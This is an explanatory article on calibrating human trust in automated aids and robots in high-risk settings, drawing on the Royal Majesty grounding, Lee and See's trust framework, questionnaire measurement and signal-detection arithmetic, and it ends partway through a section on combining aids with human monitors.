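# Trust calibration in high-risk human–robot interaction

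## Trust, reliance and high-risk machines

Trust calibration is the match between how far people trust a machine and what the machine can do. Psychologists and engineers study it because people increasingly work beside machines and must decide, often under pressure, whether to follow them, leave them alone or overrule them. Someone who trusts a poor machine may let it do harm, and someone who distrusts a good one gives up its help or protection. Much of the early research dealt with aircraft and industrial plants, and researchers later applied its ideas to robots.

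Some of these machines are automated aids, which only give a judgement, warning or recommendation that a person may follow or reject. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an aid for a person searching photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier. The program scans each photograph for contrasts that suggest a human figure, then displays "present" or "absent". The person still decides whether a soldier is there.

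Other machines act unless somebody stops them. The autopilot of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, steered along a programmed track and corrected for wind and current by itself. The officers on the bridge only had to watch and step in if something went wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported its investigation of the ship's grounding in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

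Robots also have bodies and may move among people or inside them. A surgical robot moves instruments within a patient's abdomen while a surgeon steers from a console. In *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Lewis, Sycara and Walker distinguish autonomous robots from ordinary automation by their ability to respond to situations their designers did not program or foresee. This ability makes their behavior harder to predict. A surgical robot that only follows the surgeon's hands has little of that autonomy, but its errors can still injure the patient.

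A setting is high-risk when a wrong decision to follow or override the machine can cause severe harm, especially if there is little time to check and no way to undo the result. An air-defence crew may face all three conditions, as when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003. The officers of the Royal Majesty had more than a day to check their position, but the setting was still high-risk because 1,509 people were aboard. According to Lewis and colleagues, people are less willing to use automation when bad consequences are more probable, and after losing trust in a machine, they take longer to use it again if the stakes are high.

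### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, which may be another person or a machine, will help them reach a goal under conditions of "uncertainty and vulnerability". The person is uncertain because they cannot be sure how the agent will perform, and vulnerable because they stand to lose something if it performs badly. Trust in a machine arises only when someone depends on it for something.

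Earlier writers had used "trust" to mean an expectation about what another party would do, a willingness to be vulnerable to that party, or the resulting state of vulnerability. Lee and See separate these meanings using a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, a ship's officer may believe that the satellite receiver has been accurate for years. That belief leads to a favourable attitude towards letting it guide the ship, which is trust. The officer then intends to leave the autopilot engaged, and does so. This last step is reliance, the behaviour of acting on a machine's output or leaving a task to it.

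Trust needs to be distinguished from intention and use because other factors also affect whether an operator intends to use a machine and whether they do. If trust meant use, a researcher who saw an operator switch on a controller could not ask whether the reason was trust, a heavy workload or an order from the company. An operator may trust an automatic controller fully and intend to use it, yet be too busy to set it up in time. Sometimes engaging the machine takes more effort than it saves, and it makes sense for the operator to do the job by hand even if they trust the machine.

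People can also rely on a machine without trusting it. Operators who doubt a machine may still use it because they doubt their own skill more, or because their employer requires it. Lewis and colleagues describe research in which a robot's errors led people to rate it as less reliable and trustworthy but did not change whether they followed its advice. Researchers using only a questionnaire could have concluded that the errors had made those people more careful.

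A machine's trustworthiness, unlike a user's trust in it, consists of the properties that make relying on it reasonable for a given task and setting. One such property is reliability, which is how often the machine is right or works as intended under stated conditions. Lee and See group the information that bears on trust into performance (what the machine does and how well), process (how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). It may therefore be reasonable to rely on a machine for one job but not another. Bad weather or poor maintenance can also lower the machine's capability while the user's trust stays the same.

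Trust can also change while the machine stays the same. In an experiment by James Bliss and colleagues that Lee and See describe, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings. Gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this delay, although the alarm had become no more trustworthy.

### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its standard names for the two ways in which reliance goes wrong. Misuse is relying on a machine when one should not, and disuse is failing to rely on it when one should. They added a third term, abuse, for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effects on the people who must work with the result. Such decisions can encourage both misuse and disuse by users.

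The voyage of the Royal Majesty is a well-documented case of misuse. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna had come loose, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the change and stopped correcting for wind and current. The receiver chirped for one second, then displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. None of the watch officers noticed the letters, although they all knew what they meant.

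The officers had an alarm for bad position data, but it compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's dead-reckoned estimate. Both now used the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed. The officers also plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, using coordinates from the same receiver.

On the second evening, the second officer failed to find a buoy marking the shipping lane but told the master he had seen it. He later testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead, but he took no action. The ship ran aground off Nantucket, some 34 hours out of port and 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. The crew consulted a separate radio-navigation set on the bridge only after the grounding, and it gave the ship's true position. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue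 came to about $7 million.

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance first among the causes, followed by inadequate training by the cruise line, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. The receiver had worked well for three and a half years, and the officers' trust fitted that record but not the receiver's condition on that voyage. The investigators concluded that, after years of good performance, the officers may have stopped seeing any need for a second source.

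Disuse is harder to see because missing out on a benefit doesn't leave an accident to investigate. The usual example comes from Shoshana Zuboff, who studied the computerisation of work at several sites, including three paper mills (*Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a 1988 review of her book in The Christian Science Monitor). Lee and See cite her for paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefits. They also quote an operator from her study who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire: "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells." The discomfort was reasonable, because computerisation had removed the evidence such an operator could use to check the machine. The officers of the Royal Majesty, by contrast, had plenty of independent evidence and did not use it.

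Lee and See don't report how well the rejected controllers worked, so the mills illustrate disuse but don't prove that the operators were wrong. Dzindolet and colleagues provide firmer evidence from a laboratory experiment, in which 67 per cent of college students ignored an aid's decisions even after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

Outside the laboratory, false alarms are a common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who overlook the base rate, which is how often the dangerous condition occurs. Suppose an alarm detects 99 per cent of real dangers and sounds wrongly in 1 per cent of safe cases. If one case in a thousand is dangerous, only about one alarm in eleven will be genuine. An operator who learns to ignore such an alarm is responding to real experience, but will also ignore it when the danger is real.

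### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the use of a machine's output as a mental shortcut instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term in 1996. It can cause errors of omission, in which the user does not respond to a critical situation, and errors of commission, in which the user follows the machine's advice without analysing the other available information.

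The effect can be subtler than blind obedience. In a study by Layton, Smith and McCoy that Dzindolet and colleagues summarise, many pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan, although they were free to look further. Accepting an aid's suggestion without exploring alternatives is often reasonable, as Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledge, because a decent aid is usually right. It becomes misuse when the aid is wrong and the user has not checked it.

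In practice, complacency means checking a machine too little because nothing has aroused doubt. The human-factors researcher Earl Wiener described it in 1981 as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". It is closely related to workload. Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues found in 1993 that people with several tasks often missed failures of a highly reliable automated system, whereas in an earlier study, people whose only task was to monitor the automation caught almost all of its failures. Later experiments with experienced pilots and with rarer faults had similar results, so neither inexperience nor an unrealistic failure rate explains the missed failures.

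"Complacency" may be an unfair word for this. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied trust in automation, argued that someone who rarely checks a machine that rarely fails may be dividing their attention as well as possible, and will still miss some failures. Attitude scales do not resolve the question either. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4 per cent of automation failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent, the opposite of what the scale's name suggests.

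Authors do not always distinguish the two terms, but the Royal Majesty case shows why the distinction is useful. The crew failed to monitor the receiver when they overlooked "SOL" and "DR" for a day and a half. They showed automation bias when they treated the receiver's position as good enough reason to report a buoy that nobody had seen.

### How trust entered the study of automation

By 1975, the engineer Thomas Sheridan had suggested that trust might govern how people deal with automation, as it governs how they deal with one another. Bonnie Muir developed this into a theory in 1987. She drew on the sociologist Bernard Barber's view that people expect persistence, technical competence and fiduciary responsibility (the duty to put another's interests first) from those they trust. She also took from research on close relationships the idea that trust rests first on predictability, then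 on dependability, and finally on faith that the other party will cope with the unknown. She predicted that trust in a machine would drop quickly after a failure and recover slowly.

John Lee and Neville Moray tested these ideas in experiments published in 1992 and 1994, using a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. Participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of its three subsystems by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and they could switch at any time. One subsystem failed occasionally under both manual and automatic control. After each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control.

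Trust did fall after faults, though not all at once. Under continual faults it reached its lowest point only after six trials, and then crept back up while the faults went on, as operators learned to work around them. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can account for the way trust changes. In its simplest form such an equation reads

dT/dt = (T* − T) / τ

where T is the operator's present trust, T* is the level that the machine's current performance would eventually produce, and τ is a time constant. Trust moves fastest when the gap between T and T* is widest, and closes about 63 per cent of the gap in a time τ. An operator with a large τ goes on trusting a machine long after it has begun to fail. Nobody could come to harm in a simulated juice plant, and since high stakes slow people's return to a machine they have stopped trusting, recovery there was probably quicker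 than it would be with a weapon or in an operating theatre.

Operators tended to choose the plant's automatic controllers when they trusted them more than their own skill, and manual control when they trusted them less. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, fitted a statistical model based on this comparison to the operators' choices and accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in their use of the three controllers. But the model also included each operator's standing bias towards manual or automatic control, which may explain much of that variance. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that, contrary to what Muir's theory implied, participants rarely changed a subsystem's setting within a session, even after it had failed.

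Muir's sequence from predictability to faith has less support. In Muir and Moray's 1996 experiments on a simulated plant, faith mattered early and predictability late. Lee and See suggest that the order depends on what people know at the start, because those operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before seeing it perform. The reversed order is also in doubt, because Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

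The link between trust and use is better supported. Muir and Moray found that the two were highly correlated, and that operators monitored automation less the more they trusted it. Together, these tendencies can make errors in trust self-reinforcing. Operators who distrust an automatic pump controller run the pump by hand, so they never see whether the controller has improved. Those who trust it highly rarely check it, and their trust may keep growing despite faults they do not notice.

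## What it means for trust to be calibrated

To say that an operator trusts a machine too much, a researcher needs some idea of how much trust would have been right. Bonnie Muir wrote about calibrating trust in 1987, and Lee and See later gave the definition that researchers still use, in which calibrated trust matches the machine's capabilities. Trust can match those capabilities on average and still be little help in deciding when to follow the machine, so Lee and See add further terms.

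### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See explain these terms with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the machine's capability, the vertical axis shows the person's trust, and a diagonal line marks where the two match. Points above the line represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent too little trust, which may lead to disuse. Lee and See label the lower region "distrust", but "undertrust" is the safer word because a person can trust a capable machine too little without believing that it will fail.

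Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Lee and See credit the idea to a 1998 paper by Marvin Cohen, Raja Parasuraman and Jared Freeman. When a machine's capability varies widely, resolution is good if the person's trust varies just as widely and poor if it barely changes. People seem to differ in their resolution. In several studies that Lee and See cite, some participants' trust changed substantially with the machine's capability, while others' changed little.

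Poor resolution can produce overtrust and undertrust in the same group of people. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 studies that tried to calibrate people's trust. In some of them, participants overtrusted unreliable systems and undertrusted highly reliable ones. On Lee and See's graph, these participants' trust would form a line flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right.

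Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function or mode according to what it can do. An officer on the Royal Majesty could have kept trusting the autopilot to hold a heading while doubting the position it used. With high temporal specificity, a person's trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, including those caused by the surroundings. The officers' trust had low temporal specificity because it did not change when the receiver lost its signal.

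Experiments suggest that functional specificity is hard to achieve. Wischnewski and colleagues summarise a study by Walliser and colleagues in which one inaccurate system led people to check similar but independent systems more often and trust them less. Holländer and colleagues found that when one subsystem of an automated vehicle failed, people trusted the whole vehicle less. That may be sensible if the parts share a weakness, but if they don't, people end up trusting sound components too little.

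### An aid that works worse in dust

Suppose an aid identifies vehicles from camera images. It is right 95 per cent of the time in clear air and 65 per cent in dust. Half the cases fall under each condition, so it is right 80 per cent of the time overall. Ruth expects it to be right 80 per cent of the time in both conditions, while Tom expects its actual accuracy in each. Working alone, Ruth and Tom are each right 75 per cent of the time in either condition, and each follows the aid whenever they think it is more likely to be right than they are.

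Ruth always follows the aid and scores 80 per cent. Tom follows it in clear air, where it is right 95 per cent of the time, and uses his own judgement in dust, where he is right 75 per cent of the time, so he averages 85 per cent. Both judge the aid's average accuracy correctly, but only Tom knows when to override it. Ruth's trust lacks resolution, and it also lacks temporal specificity because the dust comes and goes.

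Two more operators with the same skill show how calibration and resolution can differ. Clara's trust in the aid drops only from 84 per cent in clear air to 76 per cent in dust. Sam's trust differs by the full 30 points between the two conditions, but it is 25 points too low in both.

| Operator | Trust in clear air | Trust in dust | When they follow the aid | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
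| Ruth | 80% | 80% | Always | 80% |
| Tom | 95% | 65% | In clear air | 85% |
| Clara | 84% | 76% | Always | 80% |
| Sam | 70% | 40% | Never | 75% |

Clara has noticed that dust matters, but this doesn't improve her decisions because her trust in the robot never falls below her confidence in herself. Sam's trust has better resolution than Clara's, but Sam makes worse decisions.

Tom's advantage over Ruth also depends on how accurate they are without the aid. If both were right only 60 per cent of the time alone, they should follow the aid even in dust, and Tom's more detailed knowledge would give him no advantage. His advantage is largest, at 7.5 percentage points, when their own accuracy equals the aid's average accuracy.

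Even Tom's trust is calibrated only for the conditions he distinguishes. The aid's 65 per cent in dust might be an average of 80 per cent in thin dust and 50 per cent in thick dust. If so, Tom makes the same mistake in dust that Ruth makes across all weather. A researcher who reports that trust was calibrated therefore has to say for which conditions.

### Confidence scores, warranted trust and predicted reliability

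Engineers also use "calibrated" for the confidence scores that many AI systems attach to their outputs. A system's scores are calibrated if they match how often it is correct. For example, about 90 per cent of the answers it scores at 90 per cent should be correct. Scores can be calibrated whether or not anyone reads them. The vehicle aid could display perfectly calibrated scores of 95 per cent in clear air and 65 per cent in dust while Ruth ignored the display. Tom could have learned the same figures by experience from an aid that displayed no scores.

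Calibrated confidence scores can make it easier for people to calibrate their trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that chooses between two answers and is right only half the time, no better than chance. If its errors follow a pattern, and an explanation or a calibrated score reveals that pattern, a user can tell which answers to accept. The paper concludes that trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones, rather than trusting its general performance.

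Jacovi and colleagues also call trust warranted if the machine's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. Their example is a user who trusts a model's predictions because the interface looks good. Good interfaces and good models often go together, since a large budget tends to pay for both. But if someone made the model worse and left the interface alone, this user's trust would stay the same. The trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is trustworthy.

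Trust can thus be at the right level for the wrong reason. Suppose Ruth took her figure of 80 per cent from a brochure for a different product. Her trust would match the aid's average performance by luck, and only until the aid changed. Writers often treat calibrated trust and warranted trust as the same thing. For example, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) describes warranted trust as trust calibrated with trustworthiness.

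Calibrated trust and warranted trust are tested differently. To test calibration, a researcher compares the level of trust with the machine's capability. To test whether trust is warranted, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring trust, changing the machine's real trustworthiness, and measuring trust again. The researcher might handicap the machine or replace it with one that is always right. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Sam would do well on this test because his trust falls by 30 points when the aid's accuracy does, even though he trusts the aid far too little throughout.

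Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman held the simpler view that trust in a decision aid is the user's prediction of how reliable the aid will be in the circumstances. This makes calibration easy to define, because trust and reliability are both probabilities, as in the example of Ruth and Tom. For Lee and See, such a prediction is a belief, and trust is the attitude that develops from it. For example, two people could agree that a surgical robot works properly 99 per cent of the time, but one could still be reluctant to depend on it.

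On the simpler view, trust is a prediction of how often a system makes errors, so it should not depend on how much harm an error would do. The evidence on this conflicts. In studies reviewed by Wischnewski and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that people judged tools for detecting fraudulent websites less trustworthy when the consequences were more severe, but Yin and colleagues found no effect of stakes on trust.

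### Measuring trust with questionnaires

If trust is an attitude, the natural way to measure it is to ask people about it. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues published the most popular questionnaire in a 1998 report for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, and followed it with a journal article in 2000. The questionnaire has 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", which people rate from 1 to 7. Five of the statements express distrust, so researchers reverse their scores before combining all 12 into one figure.

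Suppose Ruth's average answer on a scale from 1 to 7 is 5.5, and the aid is right 80 per cent of the time. Dividing 5.5 by 7 gives 79 per cent, which suggests nearly perfect calibration. But the scale starts at 1, and 5.5 lies 75 per cent of the way from 1 to 7, which suggests undertrust. Neither figure shows whether her trust is calibrated, because agreeing fairly strongly with "I am confident in the system" is not an estimate of how often the system is right. Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that nobody can compare trust and capability directly, because the two lie on different scales and researchers cannot observe either one directly.

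In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which scores on a different questionnaire indicate too much or too little trust. Their 938 participants watched short videos about police facial recognition or payment by face, then completed the questionnaire. Participants also chose one of seven descriptions of their trust, from "I trust it completely" to "I completely do not trust it", which the researchers used to divide the scores into ranges. The researchers treated complete trust as a sign of possible overtrust and the two lowest descriptions as undertrust. However, they did not measure how well either technology worked, so the ranges show how strongly people trusted it but not whether they were right to. The researchers also say that the scores need to be interpreted in context.

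The questionnaire by Jian and colleagues also has weaknesses as a measure of trust alone. They asked people how closely various words related to trust or distrust, then used the results to write statements. Reviewers for a George Mason University database of research scales (2025) point out that the developers did not report how they turned the words into statements, and may never have tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the questionnaire skews answers towards positive ratings. A researcher could therefore mistake high scores caused by the wording for overtrust.

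It is also unclear whether the 12 statements measure one thing. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, because the more closely people associated a word with trust, the less they associated it with distrust. Later researchers tested this with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of answers that rise and fall together. In 2008, Spain and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 60 students after each of three trials with an automated aid and found that trust and distrust were related but distinct.

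In *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, a study for the US Army, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) also concluded that trust and distrust are separate factors. They used 503 completed questionnaires from six studies in which people worked with an autonomous agent to find targets in a simulation. After the researchers reversed the distrust scores, the correlation between the trust and distrust scores was 0.56. It should have been much closer to 1 if both sets of questions had measured a single attitude well.

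In one of the six studies, with 20 participants, Wright and colleagues also compared the answers with how reliable participants thought the agent was. Answers to the trust statements correlated with perceived reliability under all four conditions, but answers to the distrust statements did so under only one. This is weak evidence that distrust has little to do with reliability, because correlations are easy to miss in such a small sample. The wording may also explain part of the division between the trust and distrust statements. People often answer negative statements differently from positive ones regardless of content, and here all five negative statements come before the positive ones.

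Still, the usual practice of combining all the responses into one score is hard to defend. One of the seven "trust" statements is about familiarity with the system, and a person may be familiar with a machine they know to be bad. Wright and colleagues recommend scoring trust and distrust separately, but researchers would then have two scores to plot on a graph with only one axis for trust.

### Stated estimates and observed reliance

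Asking people how often they expect a machine to be right avoids the problem of units. Researchers can then score the answers as meteorologists score forecasts. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and an error as 0. Lower scores are better. Ruth's estimates for the vehicle aid would score 0.16 and Tom's 0.1375. Both are right on average, so the difference comes entirely from Tom's better resolution.

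A stated estimate measures trust itself only if trust is a prediction, as Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman argued. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how people treat trust and estimated accuracy. In the study, 418 people in the UK judged an AI system that looked for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. After each of 15 cases, they used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. The correlations between the three ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. This may be because trust in such a task amounts to little more than predicted accuracy, or because people who see three similar sliders 15 times give all three the same answer.

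Ventura and colleagues then measured calibration as the distance between people's trust ratings and the system's actual performance, which they assessed with six benchmarks. These included accuracy (the share of all answers that were right) and recall (the share of real melanomas that the system detected). Scores on a 30-item trust questionnaire came closest to recall, and the case-by-case trust ratings came closest to accuracy on the cases each person had seen. The researchers warn that both matches may be due to chance. The choice of benchmark matters for a cancer test because a system can be right about most harmless moles and still miss many melanomas.

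Measuring calibration as a distance can also make people seem more perceptive than they are. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the aid performed better on some sets than on others. The set explained about 7 per cent of the variation in participants' estimates of the aid's accuracy, but on average 33 per cent of the variation in how far those estimates lay from the benchmarks. Ventura and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the differences in performance, though much of the increase could arise simply because the benchmarks differed between sets. If everyone had answered 70 regardless of what they saw, those with an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time would have counted as well calibrated, and those with a worse aid as overtrusting.

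A third approach is to compare what people do with a standard of correct reliance. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a study by Jensen and colleagues in which participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could hand any image to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate the best number of images to delegate. In one condition, delegating 18 images counted as overtrust and delegating 10 counted as undertrust.

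Safety depends on how people behave, but behaviour is a coarse measure of trust. Ruth and Clara both follow the vehicle aid every time, so an observer could not tell that Clara knows it performs worse in dust. Someone who delegates 18 images may also just want less work. Measuring trust through behaviour suits aids whose advice people can accept or reject case by case. With a machine that acts by itself, such as a self-driving car, researchers can do little more than record when people take over.

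### How studies measure calibration in practice

Most of the studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed used none of these methods to check whether trust was at the right level. Most commonly, researchers had people use systems of higher and lower reliability and checked whether they trusted the more reliable one more. Tom, Clara and Sam would all pass this test, although Clara overtrusts the vehicle aid in dust and Sam undertrusts it everywhere. Wischnewski and colleagues advise researchers to avoid such purely relative measures.

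Other studies calculated the correlation between trust and reliability. Wischnewski and colleagues prefer this method because it at least connects the two quantities. But a correlation shows only whether trust rises and falls with capability, not how high trust is or how much it changes, so Tom, Clara and Sam would again get the same result. Only 18 of the 96 papers compared people's behaviour with an ideal. Benk and Sokol observe in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) that researchers tend to measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although they are distinct ideas.

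The timing of the measurement also matters. One study in the review found that ratings at each moment of an interaction reflected trust better than a single rating at the end. A questionnaire given only after a session cannot show whether people's trust fell when the dust came down and recovered when it cleared. Shorter, more frequent questions would show this, but researchers usually write them for each study, and a single improvised question is less reliable than an established scale.

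The people and settings in these studies also differ from those in high-risk work. Wischnewski and colleagues found 61 laboratory studies, 40 online studies and no field studies. Only eight of the laboratory studies recruited experts, and only two of the 96 papers concerned medicine. Many other medical papers did not qualify because the researchers had tried to raise trust without considering whether the system deserved it. Participants usually had little to lose. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust, because nothing is at risk. They examined seven sets of language tasks that researchers use to test explanations of AI decisions, and judged that only two or three involved enough effort and risk.

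Measuring calibration also requires knowing the right answer. Benk and Sokol argue that researchers now apply the idea to decisions for which nobody knows it. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI system which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The system correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The hiker was right to trust the system about which path was shorter, but measuring that trust does not help determine whether taking the path was a good decision.

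Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for problems with clear goals and known alternatives, and many high-risk uses of machines include such problems. For example, a vehicle on a screen is either friendly or hostile, and investigators can often establish which afterwards. It is harder to tell how often a system gives the right advice about whether to operate on a patient, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice.

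## When relying on a machine is the right choice

Relying on a machine is appropriate when it gives a better expected result than the alternative, which is usually the person's own judgement. A good decision by this standard can still turn out badly. Someone who follows an aid that is right nine times in ten will sometimes be wrong, but that does not mean they should have rejected the advice. Whether a decision was misuse or disuse depends on what the person could have known when they made it.

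Suppose someone examines images with the help of an automated aid. Half the images are easy and half are hard. Alone, the person is right on 98 per cent of the easy images and 62 per cent of the hard ones, while the aid is right on 90 per cent of each.

| What the person does | Correct on easy images | Correct on hard images | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 98% | 62% | 80% |
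| Always follows the aid | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Follows it only on hard images | 98% | 90% | 94% |
| Follows it only on easy images | 90% | 62% | 76% |

The aid is more accurate than the person on average, but following it on easy images is misuse because doing so raises the error rate on those images from 2 to 10 per cent. Ignoring it on hard images is disuse. Someone who follows the aid only on easy images relies on it as often as someone who follows it only on hard ones, but makes more errors than they would without it.

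A person who can tell only whether an image is easy or hard can get at most 94 per cent right. If the person's errors are unrelated to the aid's, at least one of the two is right on about 98 per cent of images, but the person would have to know who was right in every disagreement to reach that score. A person who cannot tell easy images from hard ones should always follow the aid, which gives 90 per cent. By the same reasoning, the students in the soldier-detection experiments who ignored an aid that made half as many errors as they did were right to do so only for photographs that they had reason to think they judged better.

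### Hits, false alarms and the response criterion

Many high-risk decisions are yes-or-no judgments about ambiguous evidence, such as whether a patient has cancer or an aircraft is hostile. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals in the 1950s, separates two parts of such a decision: how well the evidence distinguishes "yes" cases from "no" cases, and how much evidence the decision-maker requires before answering "yes".

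*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the theory with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to go with high pressure in the eye. In its simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. The doctor has to pick a cutoff (the response criterion), such as 30, and diagnose glaucoma at or above it.

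Four outcomes are possible. A diseased eye above the cutoff is a hit, and one below it is a miss. A healthy eye above the cutoff is a false alarm, and one below it is a correct rejection. Lowering the cutoff produces more hits but also more false alarms, and raising it reduces both. Only better evidence, or better use of it, can increase hits without increasing false alarms.

Swets and colleagues also give an example from breast screening. A radiologist who calls for further tests whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5 per cent might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. With a cutoff of 2 per cent, the same radiologist might catch 95 cancers and alarm 50 healthy women. The radiologist recognises cancer equally well in both cases but orders further tests more readily in the second.

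The usual measure of how well someone tells the two kinds of case apart is sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means guessing. With the criterion halfway between the two kinds of case, a d′ of 1 gives 69 per cent correct answers, 2 gives 84 per cent and 3 gives 93 per cent. Doctors often use "sensitivity" to mean the hit rate alone, which, unlike d′, anyone can raise by answering "yes" more often.

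### Base rates and the cost of errors

The best criterion depends on how common the "yes" cases are and how bad each kind of error is. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010), in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, give the standard rule, which in terms of costs is

β* = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

where p is the probability of a "yes" case before anyone looks at the evidence. Each cost is the difference in value between getting that kind of case right and getting it wrong. The result, β*, is how many times likelier the evidence must be in a "yes" case than in a "no" case before "yes" is the better answer.

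Suppose an air-defence crew watches 1,000 contacts on a screen, of which 50 are hostile, and an aid classifies both hostile and friendly contacts correctly 90 per cent of the time. It will report 45 of the hostile contacts as hostile, along with 95 of the 950 friendly ones. Only 45 of its 140 "hostile" reports, or about 32 per cent, are correct, while its "friendly" reports are correct more than 99 per cent of the time. The crew should therefore trust a "friendly" report much more than a "hostile" one, although the aid is equally accurate on both kinds of contact.

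If shooting a friendly contact is 20 times as bad as missing a hostile one, firing is the better choice only when the contact is more than 20 times as likely to be hostile as friendly. That requires a probability of hostility above 20/21, or about 95 per cent. A "hostile" report from the aid raises the probability only from 5 to 32 per cent, which is a good reason to look harder but not to shoot. An operator who holds fire after such a report is therefore not disusing the aid.

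The operator's own evidence may make up the difference. Without the aid, firing makes sense only if that evidence is at least 380 times (19 × 20) more likely to come from a hostile contact than from a friendly one. A "hostile" report lowers this threshold to about 42, and a "friendly" report raises it to 3,420. An ideal user adjusts the threshold according to the aid's report and never simply obeys or ignores it.

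Further aids could also supply the missing evidence. If a second aid of the same accuracy also reported "hostile", the probability would rise to 81 per cent, and to 97 per cent with a third such report. These figures hold only if the aids' errors are unrelated, unlike those of the receiver and the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty.

Changing the relative harm of the two errors can reverse the right decision. If missing a hostile contact were 20 times as bad as a wrongful shot, firing would be right whenever the probability that the contact was hostile exceeded about 5 per cent, and the aid's "hostile" report would be enough to justify it. The aid is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy alone cannot show when people should act on its output.

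People take base rates and the consequences of errors into account, but not enough. When the best criterion is very strict or very lenient, they tend to choose a more moderate one, which psychologists call "sluggish beta". Machines can reduce this problem. *Decision support improves information integration and criterion placement* (2024) used a simulated military task to test an aid that optimally combined several readings with the base rates. People using it moved their criteria towards the best values, but their performance still fell short of ideal.

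### Why the best aid alone may not make the best team

An aid that gives alerts has its own criterion, which its designers or users must set. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed systems in which an automatic monitor alerts a person, who then examines the data and decides what to do. Such systems are common on flight decks and in power plant control rooms. Designers usually chose the setting that gave the monitor the best hit and false alarm rates on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed mathematically that this setting does not give the best performance for the person and the machine together.

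The aid in the air-defence example produces 140 "hostile" reports per 1,000 contacts. Suppose the crew has time to check only 40 of them, and a check always reveals the truth. If they choose the 40 at random, they will find about 13 of the 50 hostile contacts.

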